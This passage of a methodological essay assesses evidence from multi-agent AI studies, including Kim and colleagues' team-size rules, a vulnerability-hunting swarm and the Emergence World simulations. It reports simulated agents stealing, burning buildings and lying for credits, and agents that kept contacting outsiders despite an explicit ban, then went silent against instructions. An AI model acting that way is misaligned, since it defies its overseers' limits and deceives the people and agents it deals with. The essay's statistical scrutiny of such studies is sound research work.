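Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two benchmarks to how well the work divides. Separate agents can study a company's revenue, costs and competitors at the same time, but each step in Minecraft changes the materials available for the next. This is plausible, but the benchmarks differ in many other ways. The researchers' complexity score is almost the same for both, at 0.407 for Finance-Agent and 0.419 for PlanCraft. In the longer version, they based the score partly on how much teams' performance had dropped, so the score can't be independent evidence of why performance dropped. A better test would vary one benchmark, for instance by writing finance questions in which each step needs the previous answer.

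### Equal limits and equal spending

The researchers say they matched the maximum number of steps across structures by giving a single agent more steps than each member of a team. The first version also reports an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for all structures, but its other figures are hard to reconcile with equal budgets. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The single agent also had about three times as many successes per token as the centralised team and five times as many as the hybrid team. Since their overall success rates were nearly the same (46.6%, 46.3% and 45.2%), the centralised team must have used roughly three times as many tokens as the single agent, and the hybrid team five times as many. The settings in the longer version allow a single agent 10 steps, while three agents under an orchestrator can take up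 to 45 between them.

This affects the gains more than the losses. If teams did worse on PlanCraft despite using more tokens, the single agent did not win by having more computing. On Finance-Agent, some of the teams' gain may come from extra computing, and the fair comparison would be a single agent with three times as many tokens. The step limits may have hurt teams on tasks that need a long unbroken sequence of steps, since an agent in a centralised team could take only three steps before reporting back. A deployer could remove that limit.

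### The 45% rule

According to Kim and colleagues, extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds in more than about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from an equation that predicts the success rate from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and several measures of coordination. Two terms in the first version determine the threshold, where n is the number of agents and P is the single agent's score:

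0.063 × log(1 + n) − 0.408 × P × log(1 + n)

The two effects cancel out when P = 0.063 / 0.408 = 0.154. Above that value, adding agents lowers the predicted success rate, all else equal. P is measured in standard deviations from the average, and the researchers convert 0.154 to a success rate of about 45%.

The first four benchmarks offer little evidence about what happens near that threshold. Single agents averaged 32%, 35%, 57% and 63% on them, and the threshold falls in the gap between 35% and 57%. On the easiest, WorkBench, a decentralised team still did 5.7% better than a single agent.

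For the two benchmarks in the longer version, the researchers list the results for each of nine models. The single agent scored below 45% in nine of the 18 pairs of model and benchmark, and the best of the four teams beat it in all nine. In the other nine pairs, the best team won once, tied once and lost seven times.

Part of this pattern would appear even if teams made no difference. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so a single agent can score high or low by chance, which makes the teams look worse or better than they are. Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams also favours the teams. If we average the four teams instead, they did worse than the single agent in all nine pairs above the threshold, by about 14 points on average, and better in six of the nine below it. The warning against using teams above 45% therefore has more support than the advice to use them below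 it. Engineers can keep chance scores from creating this pattern by running the single agent twice, using one set of runs to decide which side of the threshold it is on and the other to calculate the gain.

The longer version presents the rule as its most robust result, but the p-value it gives, 0.004, is for the term for the single agent's score alone. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect.) In the first version this term was positive, meaning that systems generally do better on tasks where a single agent does better. The term behind the threshold combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, and its p-value is 0.105 after the researchers account for similarities among results from the same benchmark.

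The rule still gives deployers a reason to measure a single agent before building a team. They need to repeat the measurement when a better model comes out, because a task that was below the threshold may then be above it.

### Choosing a structure and predicting a score

The equation picked the best structure for 87% of held-out configurations, those not used to fit it. Its cross-validated R² in the longer version is only 0.373. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

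Both figures can be right because some errors do not affect the choice. Suppose a single agent succeeds in 30% of tasks, a hybrid team in 45% and a centralised team in 50%, while the equation predicts 50%, 65% and 70%. Each prediction is 20 points too high, but the centralised team still comes first. An error that shifts all the structures equally lowers R² without changing the ranking. Choosing is also easy when the gaps are wide, as on PlanCraft, where the single agent beat every team by more than 20 points.

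The 87% needs a baseline too. In the first version, Kim and colleagues compared it with random choice, which is right 20% of the time, and with a model that uses only general ability, which is right 54% of the time. A stronger baseline would be a rule that picks whichever structure won most often on the same benchmark. That rule would be available here because the held-out configurations came from benchmarks that the equation had already been fitted to. A deployer with a new task could not use it, but would also have trouble using the equation, because one of its inputs, coordination efficiency, is the success rate divided by the relative number of turns, which nobody can measure without running the team first. Kim and colleagues suggest using their published averages instead.

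A test on newer models had the opposite result, with fairly good predictions and bad choices. The researchers applied the equation to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, and its predictions were off by 7.7 points on average. It ranked the hybrid team first for all three models, but the hybrid was not the best for any of them and scored between 6 and 9 points below the best structure. With GPT-5.2, the hybrid scored 39%, below a single agent's 45%. Deployers should therefore look at how far the chosen structure falls below the best one as well as how often the choice is wrong, because a wrong choice matters little if the chosen structure is almost as good as the best.

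### Error amplification

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures alone don't justify a rule that an orchestrator should be in charge because it stops errors from spreading.

The first version defines error amplification as a team's error rate divided by a single agent's, and its figure for centralised teams is about four. These can't be rates of failed tasks. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that failed every task would have a ratio of only 1.9, and the actual ratio for independent agents was 1.2. The longer version calls the measure "trace-level", meaning it concerns errors in the records of runs, and many of those errors may never reach the final answer. The first version also states that the three structures with communication reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average. A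 reader could therefore conclude from the same paper that centralised teams make errors four times as common or that they make them rarer, depending on the measure of error.

The multiples 17.2 and 4.4 are also descriptive. They are averages for structures that differ in many respects, so they do not show that error amplification made one structure worse than another. The regression tests this more directly. In the first version, the term that combined error amplification with the number of tools had a p-value of 0.007. In the longer version, neither that term nor error amplification alone is distinguishable from zero. A third term, which combines error amplification with the single agent's score, has a p-value of 0.022 but is not significant after correcting for testing 19 terms at once.

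The success rates are better evidence for an orchestrator. Across the first four benchmarks, centralised teams succeeded 46.3% of the time and independent agents 37.0%, but a single agent, which needs no orchestrator, succeeded 46.6% of the time.

### What changed between the two versions

The headline figures are almost the same in both versions, but the evidence for several of the rules is much weaker in the second.

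| | December 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 180 configurations, four benchmarks | 260 configurations, six benchmarks |
| Range against a single agent | +80.9% to −70.0% | +80.8% to −70.0% |
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Best structure picked | 87% | 87% |
| Term behind the 45% rule | p below 0.001 | p = 0.105 |
| Term behind the rule that inefficient coordination hurts more with many tools | p below 0.001 | p = 0.205 |
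| Success rates on a benchmark left out of the fitting | R² of 0.89 | Described as a challenge to predict |

Most of the change in the p-values comes from a stricter test, which allows for results from the same benchmark being similar. Without that allowance, the two values in the 2026 column would be 0.004 and 0.002. The allowance is reasonable, particularly for tools, because the number of tools depends on the benchmark, so there are only six different cases for testing its effect, however many configurations the researchers run. The 0.89 was a warning sign from the start, since it is strange for an equation to predict unfamiliar benchmarks better than familiar ones.

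One result reversed because the baseline's score changed. In the first version, a centralised team with an older Claude model as orchestrator and a newer one as the other agents scored 0.42 on BrowseComp-Plus, 31% better than the 0.32 of a team using only the newer model. In the longer version, the mixed team still scores 0.42, but the team using only the newer model scores 0.43. A deployer might still prefer the mixed team if the older model is cheaper, but would no longer expect it to perform better.

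### Coordinated and independent searches for software flaws

Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities raises a different comparison problem. Forty-five agents running on Mythos Preview shared a forum and looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Together they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents, each assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

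The swarm found nearly 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents in total, but only about three times as many per million tokens (9.9 versus 3.2). About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the core directories that the independent agents were told to focus on. Counting only flaws in those directories, the swarm found roughly 4.9 per million tokens, or one and a half times as many as the independent agents, and Anthropic describes the two methods as seemingly comparable on this basis. The 4.9 figure slightly understates the swarm's rate because it still includes the tokens the swarm spent searching elsewhere.

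The swarm's agents could communicate and choose where to look, while the independent agents could do neither. Separating the two effects requires four groups, with and without communication, and with free or assigned places to search. Anthropic ran two of the four. The most important missing group is independent agents that can search anywhere. If they also found hundreds of flaws, a company could get most of the swarm's benefit by letting independent agents choose where to look.

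The purchasing engineers have the same problem with their checker and its table of running totals. They can solve it by testing a team with neither, one with only the table, one with only the checker, and one with both.

Anthropic also calls the two searches largely complementary, because only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. For a company that already runs the swarm, adding the independent agents would reveal nine more flaws for 6.5 million tokens. The swarm was finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so running it longer with the same number of tokens should reveal about 64 more, or 32 if only the core directories count. The benefit of adding a second method should therefore be compared with that of running the first one longer. The swarm's rate would eventually fall as it ran out of flaws to find, and adding the other method might then become worthwhile.

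### Why the best team size depends on the task

Deployers want to know the best number of agents. destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* summarises research on this by NTT Research and Harvard University. Performance improved at first as the researchers added agents, but beyond an optimal range the agents interpreted the same evidence in competing ways. Depending on the task, the group could then split into camps instead of agreeing.

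A simple model shows why such an optimum belongs to its task. Suppose that each agent has a probability p of noticing the fact that solves a problem, and that each pair of agents has a small cost c because they may misunderstand or distract each other. The value of a team of n agents is then

V(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − c × n(n − 1)/2

The first part, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, is the chance that at least one of n agents notices the fact. It rises quickly and then levels off as n grows, but the penalty keeps growing because each new agent adds a pair with every existing one. Adding an agent to a team of n helps only if p(1 − p)ⁿ is greater than c × n.

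With p = 0.2 and c = 0.005, the best team has eight agents. If the fact is easier to notice, so that p = 0.5, the best size falls to five. If p stays at 0.2 but communication causes less trouble, so that c = 0.001, the best size rises to 13. None of these sizes is a general property of AI agents. A study that used one task, one model and one way of communicating would find only one of these sizes.

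Real language models show the same kind of shift. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralised teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. In the simple model, more capable agents have a higher p, so a team needs fewer of them.

destinationCRM reports that teams combining models with complementary strengths did better than teams built on a single model. This finding is similarly limited, because a mixed team can beat the average single-model team without beating one that uses the best model available, which is the relevant comparison for a deployer. Kim and colleagues made this comparison on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven centralised mixed teams did worse than a team using only the stronger model, while five of six decentralised ones did better, mostly by small amounts.

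The best team size also depends on how researchers equalise resources. If each new agent brings its own budget, the only drawback of adding one is the extra communication. A fixed total budget also leaves less for each agent, so the best team is smaller. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues concluded that fixed budgets limit effective teams to three or four agents. They based this on how fast the number of turns grew in teams of one to four, so the conclusion is an extrapolation for larger teams.

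## Counting runs and estimating rare failures

The third premise is that the difference between two designs exceeds the variation between runs. Nine of fifty runs overspent without the checker and four of fifty with it. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is −3 to 23 percentage points, so the results are consistent with the checker slightly increasing overspending or preventing nearly all of it.

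More runs would narrow the interval. Fifty runs of a three-agent team contain 150 agents and perhaps 2,000 orders, but counting each order as a separate observation would make the interval much too narrow.

### Why the run is usually the unit of analysis

The orders in one run share a budget, a set of suppliers and a history of messages. If the ordering agent misreads the budget in the first hour, the mistake affects every later order, and the other agents may repeat it. The engineers would then count one mistake many times.

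Agents that share a model also tend to act alike without influencing one another. When 30 agents on one model came online together to build a game, Anthropic saw 18 of them create a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another swarm, Anthropic asked each agent to create something impressive, and over half built either a ray tracer (a program for rendering images) or a compiler that can compile itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards.

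Statisticians describe the similarity within runs by a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if all the agents in a run do the same thing. When each agent's outcome has variance σ², the average over the m agents in a run has variance

(σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of agents by it gives the equivalent number of independent observations. For five runs of ten agents with ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the fifty agents provide about as much information as nine independent observations. The confidence interval is more than twice as wide as it would be for fifty unrelated agents.

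Adding agents to each run barely increases the effective sample size. With 100 agents in each, the five runs provide the equivalent of 9.9 independent observations, and adding more agents could not raise that above ten. Doubling the number of runs to ten, with ten agents in each, raises the effective sample size to 18.

Some similarity between copies of a model does not show up in ρ, because a habit that appears equally in every run doesn't make agents in one run more alike than agents in different runs. In a writers' workshop that Anthropic ran several times, for example, multiple agents in multiple runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Such habits make results for that model more predictable, but even a thousand runs would sample only one model. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its own did, because they will have different histories and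 won't all run on Claude.

The run is usually the right unit to count, but there are exceptions. Agents that work on separate tasks in separate environments, with no contact, can each count as a run. If the engineers replay the same week of orders fifty times, however, they learn a lot about that week and little about others, so they need to sample different weeks to generalise. Anthropic followed the usual practice in its hidden-profile experiment, in which groups of four agents vote after a discussion. It counted 400 discussions per model rather than 1,600 votes, which gives a range of about 81% to 89% around the Mythos 5 groups' 85% success rate.

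### One world per model

The choice of unit matters most when runs are long and expensive. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town, built by the US startup Emergence AI, where ten agents live for 15 days. The town has more than 40 locations, live weather and news, and over 120 tools. Agents must earn energy to survive and can pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents have tools for stealing, punching and burning down buildings.

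Emergence AI compared five such worlds with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. The table draws on the paper and the company's blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, which gives most of the crime totals.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
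| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within about four days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 (paper) or 352 (blog) | 12 |

The paper's crime measure leaves out failed attempts, which may explain the two totals for the mixed world. The verified deceptions are lies that the researchers could check against the records. In most of them, an agent begged for credits while claiming to have none. For the Claude world, the table leaves out 11 deceptions that were part of experiments the agents had announced.

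Akkil and colleagues say they ran each configuration "several times" and got broadly consistent behaviour, but do not give the number of runs. All the published figures come from one run per world, which they call representative. They make no statistical claims about which model is better. Fortune (2026) nevertheless presented the study as a way to see "what kind of world each one builds", which treats the result of a single run as a trait of the model.

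With only one world per model, we cannot separate the effect of the model from chance differences between runs, however many agents each world has. If a second Gemini world had 600 crimes, chance would be a poor explanation for the gap between Gemini and Claude, but if it had 20, the first world's 683 would be weak evidence about Gemini. The company has run the worlds that could settle this, and a list of the crimes in each would be more informative than further detail about one of them.

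The missing number of runs matters even for the starkest contrast between models. Suppose every Grok world died out and every Claude world survived. With three worlds of each, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six die, and two of them divide the worlds perfectly by model, so chance alone would produce such a split 10% of the time. With four worlds of each, the figure is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

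The difference between extinction and full survival is probably real, since the company saw consistent behaviour when it repeated the runs. The evidence for the smaller differences is much weaker. In the three worlds with survivors, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal wealth and 1 when one agent has everything, was 0.48, 0.51 and 0.59. Akkil and colleagues warn that a change in one agent's wealth can shift the coefficient materially. They also conclude that the worlds cluster in a few distinct states rather than forming a continuum, but five worlds with five different labels can't show clustering.

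### One mixed world

The company's most important claim for deployers is that agents behave differently when they share a world with agents running on other models. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a Grok-only world and in 0.4% in the mixed one. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues call this change normative drift and argue that developers should certify models in realistic mixtures of models.

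The mixed world had three Gemini agents, which committed 114, 102 and 3 violations. The first two, Flora and Mira, were partners and together committed 91% of all violations in that world. The Gemini rate in the mixed world therefore mostly reflects the behavior of one couple. Similarly, one Grok agent committed nine of the ten violations by Grok agents.

One of the two Claude agents committed all three of Claude's violations. Although the pair took 8,168 actions, the comparison is between only one mixed world and one Claude-only world. A proper test would run several worlds of each kind and calculate each model's violation rate in each world. The claim would have good support if Claude's rate were higher in nearly all the mixed worlds than in the Claude-only ones. It is already plausible because agents respond to what others do, but the size and direction of the effect on each model are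 unknown.

### What a single long run can prove

The company released a second version in September 2026. Inc. Russia reports that it had eight worlds, seven with one model each and one mixed. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026, Bloomberg) mentions seven worlds. Most of the worlds lasted 16 days, and the researchers staged attacks on them, including phishing messages and a forged memo about a law that would shut the agents down. According to Inc. Russia, the company ran each version only once and warned that the results can't be used to infer how often such behaviour occurs.

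The results can still show what is possible. In the world running on Claude Opus 4.8, the agents decided on their own to contact people outside the simulation, and four people replied. The agents kept trying through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their instructions. When the researchers closed the channel, the agents adopted a "vow of silence", and their messages to one another fell by about 81%, even though they had been instructed to continue working.

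Deployers now know that a written ban on agents contacting outsiders can fail, but they don't know whether it fails in one world in a hundred or in nearly all of them. Long runs are good at revealing that such failures are possible because some take time to appear. In the same experiment, an agent tried to open a malicious link about 46 hours after the phishing attack had ended, which a one-hour test would have missed.

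Results that recur in every world have more support than differences between worlds. In all seven worlds that survived until the phishing attack, agents recognised the threat and warned the others. If those seven were a random sample of possible worlds, we could say with 95% confidence that agents do so in at least 65% of them. The sample was not random, but the result doesn't depend on what happened in any one world. Agents in the DeepSeek world published a correction to the forged memo after 2 hours and 45 minutes, while those in the Claude world took two days. That order could easily reverse if the company ran both worlds again.

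### The case for formal verification

Emergence AI concludes from the first experiment that purely neural methods cannot reliably constrain such agents, and that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures as a foundational layer. Formal verification means proving mathematically that software meets a specification. Akkil and colleagues propose a program that checks the conditions for every tool call and blocks any call that fails them, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

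The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it benefits if customers decide that the safeguards built into models are not enough. Verdict describes the company as a builder of autonomous agents and orchestration systems for enterprises, and quotes its chief executive, Satya Nitta, as saying that "No amount of model-level guardrails" will keep such systems predictable. Nitta founded the company to build trustworthy autonomous AI, according to JDN's *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026). The conclusion may still be right, but the company's interest in it is a reason to want independent tests.

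The experiment did not compare worlds with and without a verified layer, so it does not measure how much such a layer would help. Akkil and colleagues rely partly on theory, in particular a proof by Wolf and colleagues that adversarial prompts of limited length can elicit any behaviour to which the underlying model assigns some probability. Like a single run, the proof shows that a behaviour can occur but not how often it does.

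The second experiment offers some support for blocking actions in software, since the Claude agents kept contacting outsiders despite a written ban until the researchers removed their means of doing so. The first experiment shows a limit of this approach, because a program can block a call to the arson tool, but the 18 verified deceptions in the Claude world were mostly ordinary messages. To stop them, the program would have to check every claim about credits against the ledger, and many lies are about things that no ledger records.

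### What a record without failures proves

Suppose that each run fails with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works well once n is above about 30. With no failures in 300 runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%. This bound applies to the simulation and includes no safety factor for its differences from deployment. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure.

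For a single run, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, so one crime-free Claude world is compatible with crime in up to 95% of such worlds. Five crime-free worlds would lower the bound to 45%. Counting ten agents or thousands of actions does not lower these bounds if one bad event can corrupt the whole world.

Rare failures matter because deployers use agents far more often than they test them. The chance of at least one failure in N independent uses is

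1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 per use has a 63% chance of occurring at least once in 10,000 uses. An engineer who tested the same system in 300 runs would have a 97% chance of never seeing the failure.

### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to show

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate such risks without running a test as large as the deployment. The method relies on some queries being much more likely than others to produce a bad response. For each query in a sample, it estimates the probability that the model will respond with the behaviour in question. This can be done by sampling many responses or, when the behaviour is one specific piece of text, by calculating that text's probability directly from the model. A query can therefore provide useful information even if the model has never given a bad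 response to it.

Jones and colleagues then convert each query's probability to a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the points for the worst queries, which have the highest scores, should lie close to a straight line. Extending that line gives an estimate of the worst query's score in a much larger set.

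For example, say the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. A straight line on this plot means the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in queries. Here it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the next values are about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2. The worst query's forecast failure probability is then 0.2% among 10,000 queries, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million. In practice, fitting the line takes more than two points.

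Jones and colleagues found that the method could forecast behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to three orders of magnitude in the number of queries. The method assumes that the sampled queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and that the line stays straight beyond the data. A kind of request absent from the sample could produce worse results than any the line predicts.

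The method is harder to use with multi-agent systems. A starting state takes the place of a query, and the probability of failure depends on everything the agents and the environment do afterwards. Engineers would have to rerun the simulation many times from each state. Running each of a thousand states a thousand times would take a million runs, and they would still learn little about probabilities below 1 in 1,000. They could instead stop recorded runs just before a risky action, such as placing a large order, and sample that one decision repeatedly, which takes less computation. This would show how likely the agent is to take the action at that point, but not how often the team reaches that point.

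### When agents fail together

The formula for at least one failure assumes that uses fail independently. Suppose the 10,000 uses consist of 100 occasions, and on each one 100 copies of an agent face the same situation and act identically. The chance of any failure falls from 63% to 1%, because there are only 100 independent chances of failure. The expected number of failures is still one, because whenever one copy fails, all 100 do.

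A company that looked only at the chance of any failure would think itself safer than it is. A hundred duplicate orders at once may be a nuisance if a clerk can cancel them, but a supplier may go out of business if a hundred factories drop it on the same morning. Anthropic warns that a system is more prone to sudden collapse when all its agents make the same bet. The remedy is to estimate how many failures might occur together as well as how often they occur.

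Dependence also weakens safeguards. If the ordering agent makes a mistake on 1% of orders and the checker misses 10% of mistakes, 0.1% of orders would go through with a mistake if the errors were independent. But if both agents run on one model and the checker misses half the mistakes that this model tends to make, 0.5% would go through. The engineers can find the checker's actual miss rate by testing it on mistakes that the ordering agent has made, rather than invented ones, which may be easier to spot.

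When one agent's failure causes other agents to fail, a failure rate measured on agents working alone is too low, and no adjustment for correlation will correct it. Engineers have to simulate the group and count the runs in which an error spreads.

### Many comparisons and striking runs

Akkil and colleagues report eleven indicators for their worlds, and the ranking of the worlds changes from one to another. They see this as a reason to use a broad scorecard. It also creates many opportunities for chance to produce a contrast. If two designs are identical and researchers compare them on eleven independent measures, the probability that at least one difference reaches the usual 5% significance level is

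1 − 0.95¹¹ = 43%

Comparing every pair among five worlds on all eleven indicators would take 110 tests, and at a 5% threshold five or six would appear significant by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5% but makes real effects harder to detect. A deployer who chooses the main outcome in advance avoids this problem and can treat surprises in the other measures as ideas for the next experiment.

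Publishing only the most striking runs has a similar effect. An event that happens in 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs. If the researchers describe only a run where it happened, readers can't tell whether it happened in one run or all of them. Striking episodes are easy to find in long logs, and the most striking one is unlikely to be typical.

Researchers can still use selected runs if they explain the selection. In an audit described on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic chose its main case studies from records in which the model did not mention being in an evaluation. Readers then know that the cases are not a random sample and why they may be more informative about real use. A table with the main outcome of every run would let readers see the remaining results too, with little extra work for the researchers.

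### How many runs to plan

The number of runs should depend on the smallest difference that would change the decision. Suppose each instance of overspending costs the manufacturer €2,000 on average, and the checker adds €100 to the cost of every run. The checker pays for itself only if it prevents overspending in at least 5% of runs, so the engineers need an experiment that can detect a difference of five percentage points.

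For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs needed for each design is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 corresponds to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a fall from 18% to 8%, the rates in the first experiment, takes about 174 runs per team. Detecting a fall from 18% to 13% takes about 820.

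The engineers need the larger number. If 174 runs per team gave the same rates as before, the interval for the difference would be 3 to 17 points. The checker would clearly reduce overspending but might still cost more than it saved. With 820 runs, the interval would be about 7 to 13 points, all of it above the five that the company needs.

The engineers may need fewer runs if they give both teams the same orders, stock and supplier prices and compare the results in pairs, so that difficult weeks affect both teams equally. If the outcomes within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the ten-point difference takes about 92 pairs instead of 174 runs per team. The engineers should also fix the number of runs in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. If they test the results at five evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant one, they will find a false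 difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

Running 174 worlds per condition is impractical for simulations like Emergence World. Its second version used nearly 50 billion tokens for eight worlds, or about six billion each, so 174 would take more than a trillion. Researchers with long simulations can look for very large differences, which a handful of runs may be enough to detect, or they can shorten the runs. Akkil and colleagues report that their worlds had visibly diverged within the first week. If that holds in repeated runs, researchers could stop each world after a week and run twice as many for the same money. However, some outcomes keep changing for months, as the wealth rankings did in the simulated economy of Pokhara, so researchers would still need a few long runs as a check.

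The engineers should also reserve some runs for reworded prompts, because repeating one version will not show whether the result depends on its wording.

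## Telling effects of the agents from effects of the set-up

The fourth premise is that the result is not an artefact of the set-up, which would hold only in that simulation. The artificial suppliers repeat their quotes without numbering them, which causes duplicate orders. If the checker helps only by stopping those orders, its benefit is such an artefact, and more runs would only measure it more precisely.

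### Artefacts, chance and conditions

When a result disappears on a second attempt, the engineers can look at what they changed. If they changed nothing, the first result was probably chance. If they only replaced a word in the instructions with a synonym, it was an artefact of the wording. If they changed the budget to update overnight, as some companies' systems do, the checker may have a real effect that holds only in certain conditions, which a deployer can use once it knows those conditions.

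Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, ask for results that are robust to irrelevant details of the prompt and sensitive to the right causes. Engineers need to know about the deployment to decide which details are irrelevant. For example, repeated quotes are an artefact of the simulation if a company's suppliers number every quote, but a condition of the deployment if the suppliers send reminders by email. The simulation can show that the result depends on repeated quotes, but the engineers have to read the company's email to find out which case applies.

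### An audit of simulated societies

In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 42 papers from 2023 to 2025 that use language models to simulate groups of people. They could not access the simulation frameworks behind eight of the papers. Of the other 34, 31 violated at least one of six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. Two of the researchers coded each paper independently, then settled their disagreements. The counts below come from their paper-by-paper results.

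| Principle | What counts as a violation | Papers, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ only in name or number and have no traits of their own | 12 |
| Interaction | The researcher writes the other agents' behaviour into the prompt, for example "ten peers chose A" | 14 |
| Memory | Agents pass on what they have just received and retain nothing that affects later behaviour | 16 |
| Minimal control | Instructions push agents towards the expected result, although the simulation would run without them | 16 |
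| Unawareness | At least three of five language models can name the phenomenon under study, and explain it, from the prompts alone | 17 |
| Realism | The researchers claim a likeness to human society without comparing the results with data on people | 20 |

Zhou and colleagues also had the five models look for excessive control. The models flagged 65.3% of the instructions, while the human coders found it in only 47% of the papers. The models' figure is higher partly because they often mistook a description of an agent's personality for an attempt to steer it, so the human coders' figure is more trustworthy.

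A violation does not prove a result wrong, so Zhou and colleagues reran five of the published experiments under stricter conditions to find out how much the violations matter.

One experiment had reported that agents show confirmation bias when fake news spreads, but its prompt told them to show it. When researchers removed that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. The researchers then changed five words in each prompt, and the gap between the two conditions remained, so the particular wording was not the cause.

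Another experiment had found that three agents settle into "balanced" friendships, in which, for instance, the enemy of an enemy is a friend. The original prompt listed who liked whom, and agents cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's balance theory in their reasoning. In the stricter version, agents had personalities and had to work out the relationships from conversation, and balanced outcomes fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Only 5 of the 64 possible starting arrangements (about 8%) are balanced, if both members of a pair must agree on whether they are friends. Since 34.4% is well above that, Zhou and colleagues go too far in saying that the effect largely vanishes. The stricter version also changed the measure. Agents described their feelings in words, and a sentiment-analysis program sorted the descriptions into friendly and hostile, so some of the fall may come from the program's mistakes.

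In a version of the telephone game, messages lost their meaning faster when the prompt no longer told agents to relay them "as accurately as possible". In a study of herd behaviour, agents gave up their own answers less often when peers argued in conversation than when the prompt stated how many had chosen each option. The fifth rerun showed that an artefact can hide an effect as well as create one. Agents who chose friends after talking to them, instead of from a list of friend counts, formed a network that looked more like Twitter's.

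The reruns are better evidence about method than about current agents, because the fake news and telephone game reruns used GPT-3.5. PIMMUR is a standard for claims about people, and the audit left out task-oriented simulations such as software teams. Three purchasing agents with identical personalities violate the profile principle, but they are the right choice if the company will deploy three identical agents. Minimal control and unawareness matter both in simulations of people and in task-oriented ones. If only the team with the checker is told to respect the budget, that instruction may explain the whole difference between the teams' results.

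### The same agents under different rules

A set-up includes rules as well as prompts. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the agents' preferences and payoffs fixed and varied the trading rules. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers could supply it at costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain is (100 − 30) + (90 − 45) + (70 − 65) = 120, from three trades. Chupilkin ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of four models and five rules. The table gives the percentage of the possible gain that the agents realised.

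| Rule of exchange | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market: all submit sealed offers, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction: agents arrive in random order and accept a standing offer, post one or pass | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offer: sellers set prices, and buyers take one or pass | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
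| Posted bid: buyers set prices, and sellers take one or pass | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining: random pairs, one proposal from each side | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The choice of rule mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Averages ranged from 56% to 89% across rules and from 57% to 81% across models. The rule also affected which side gained more. Buyers received 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers did, because whichever side set the price tended to make overly generous offers.

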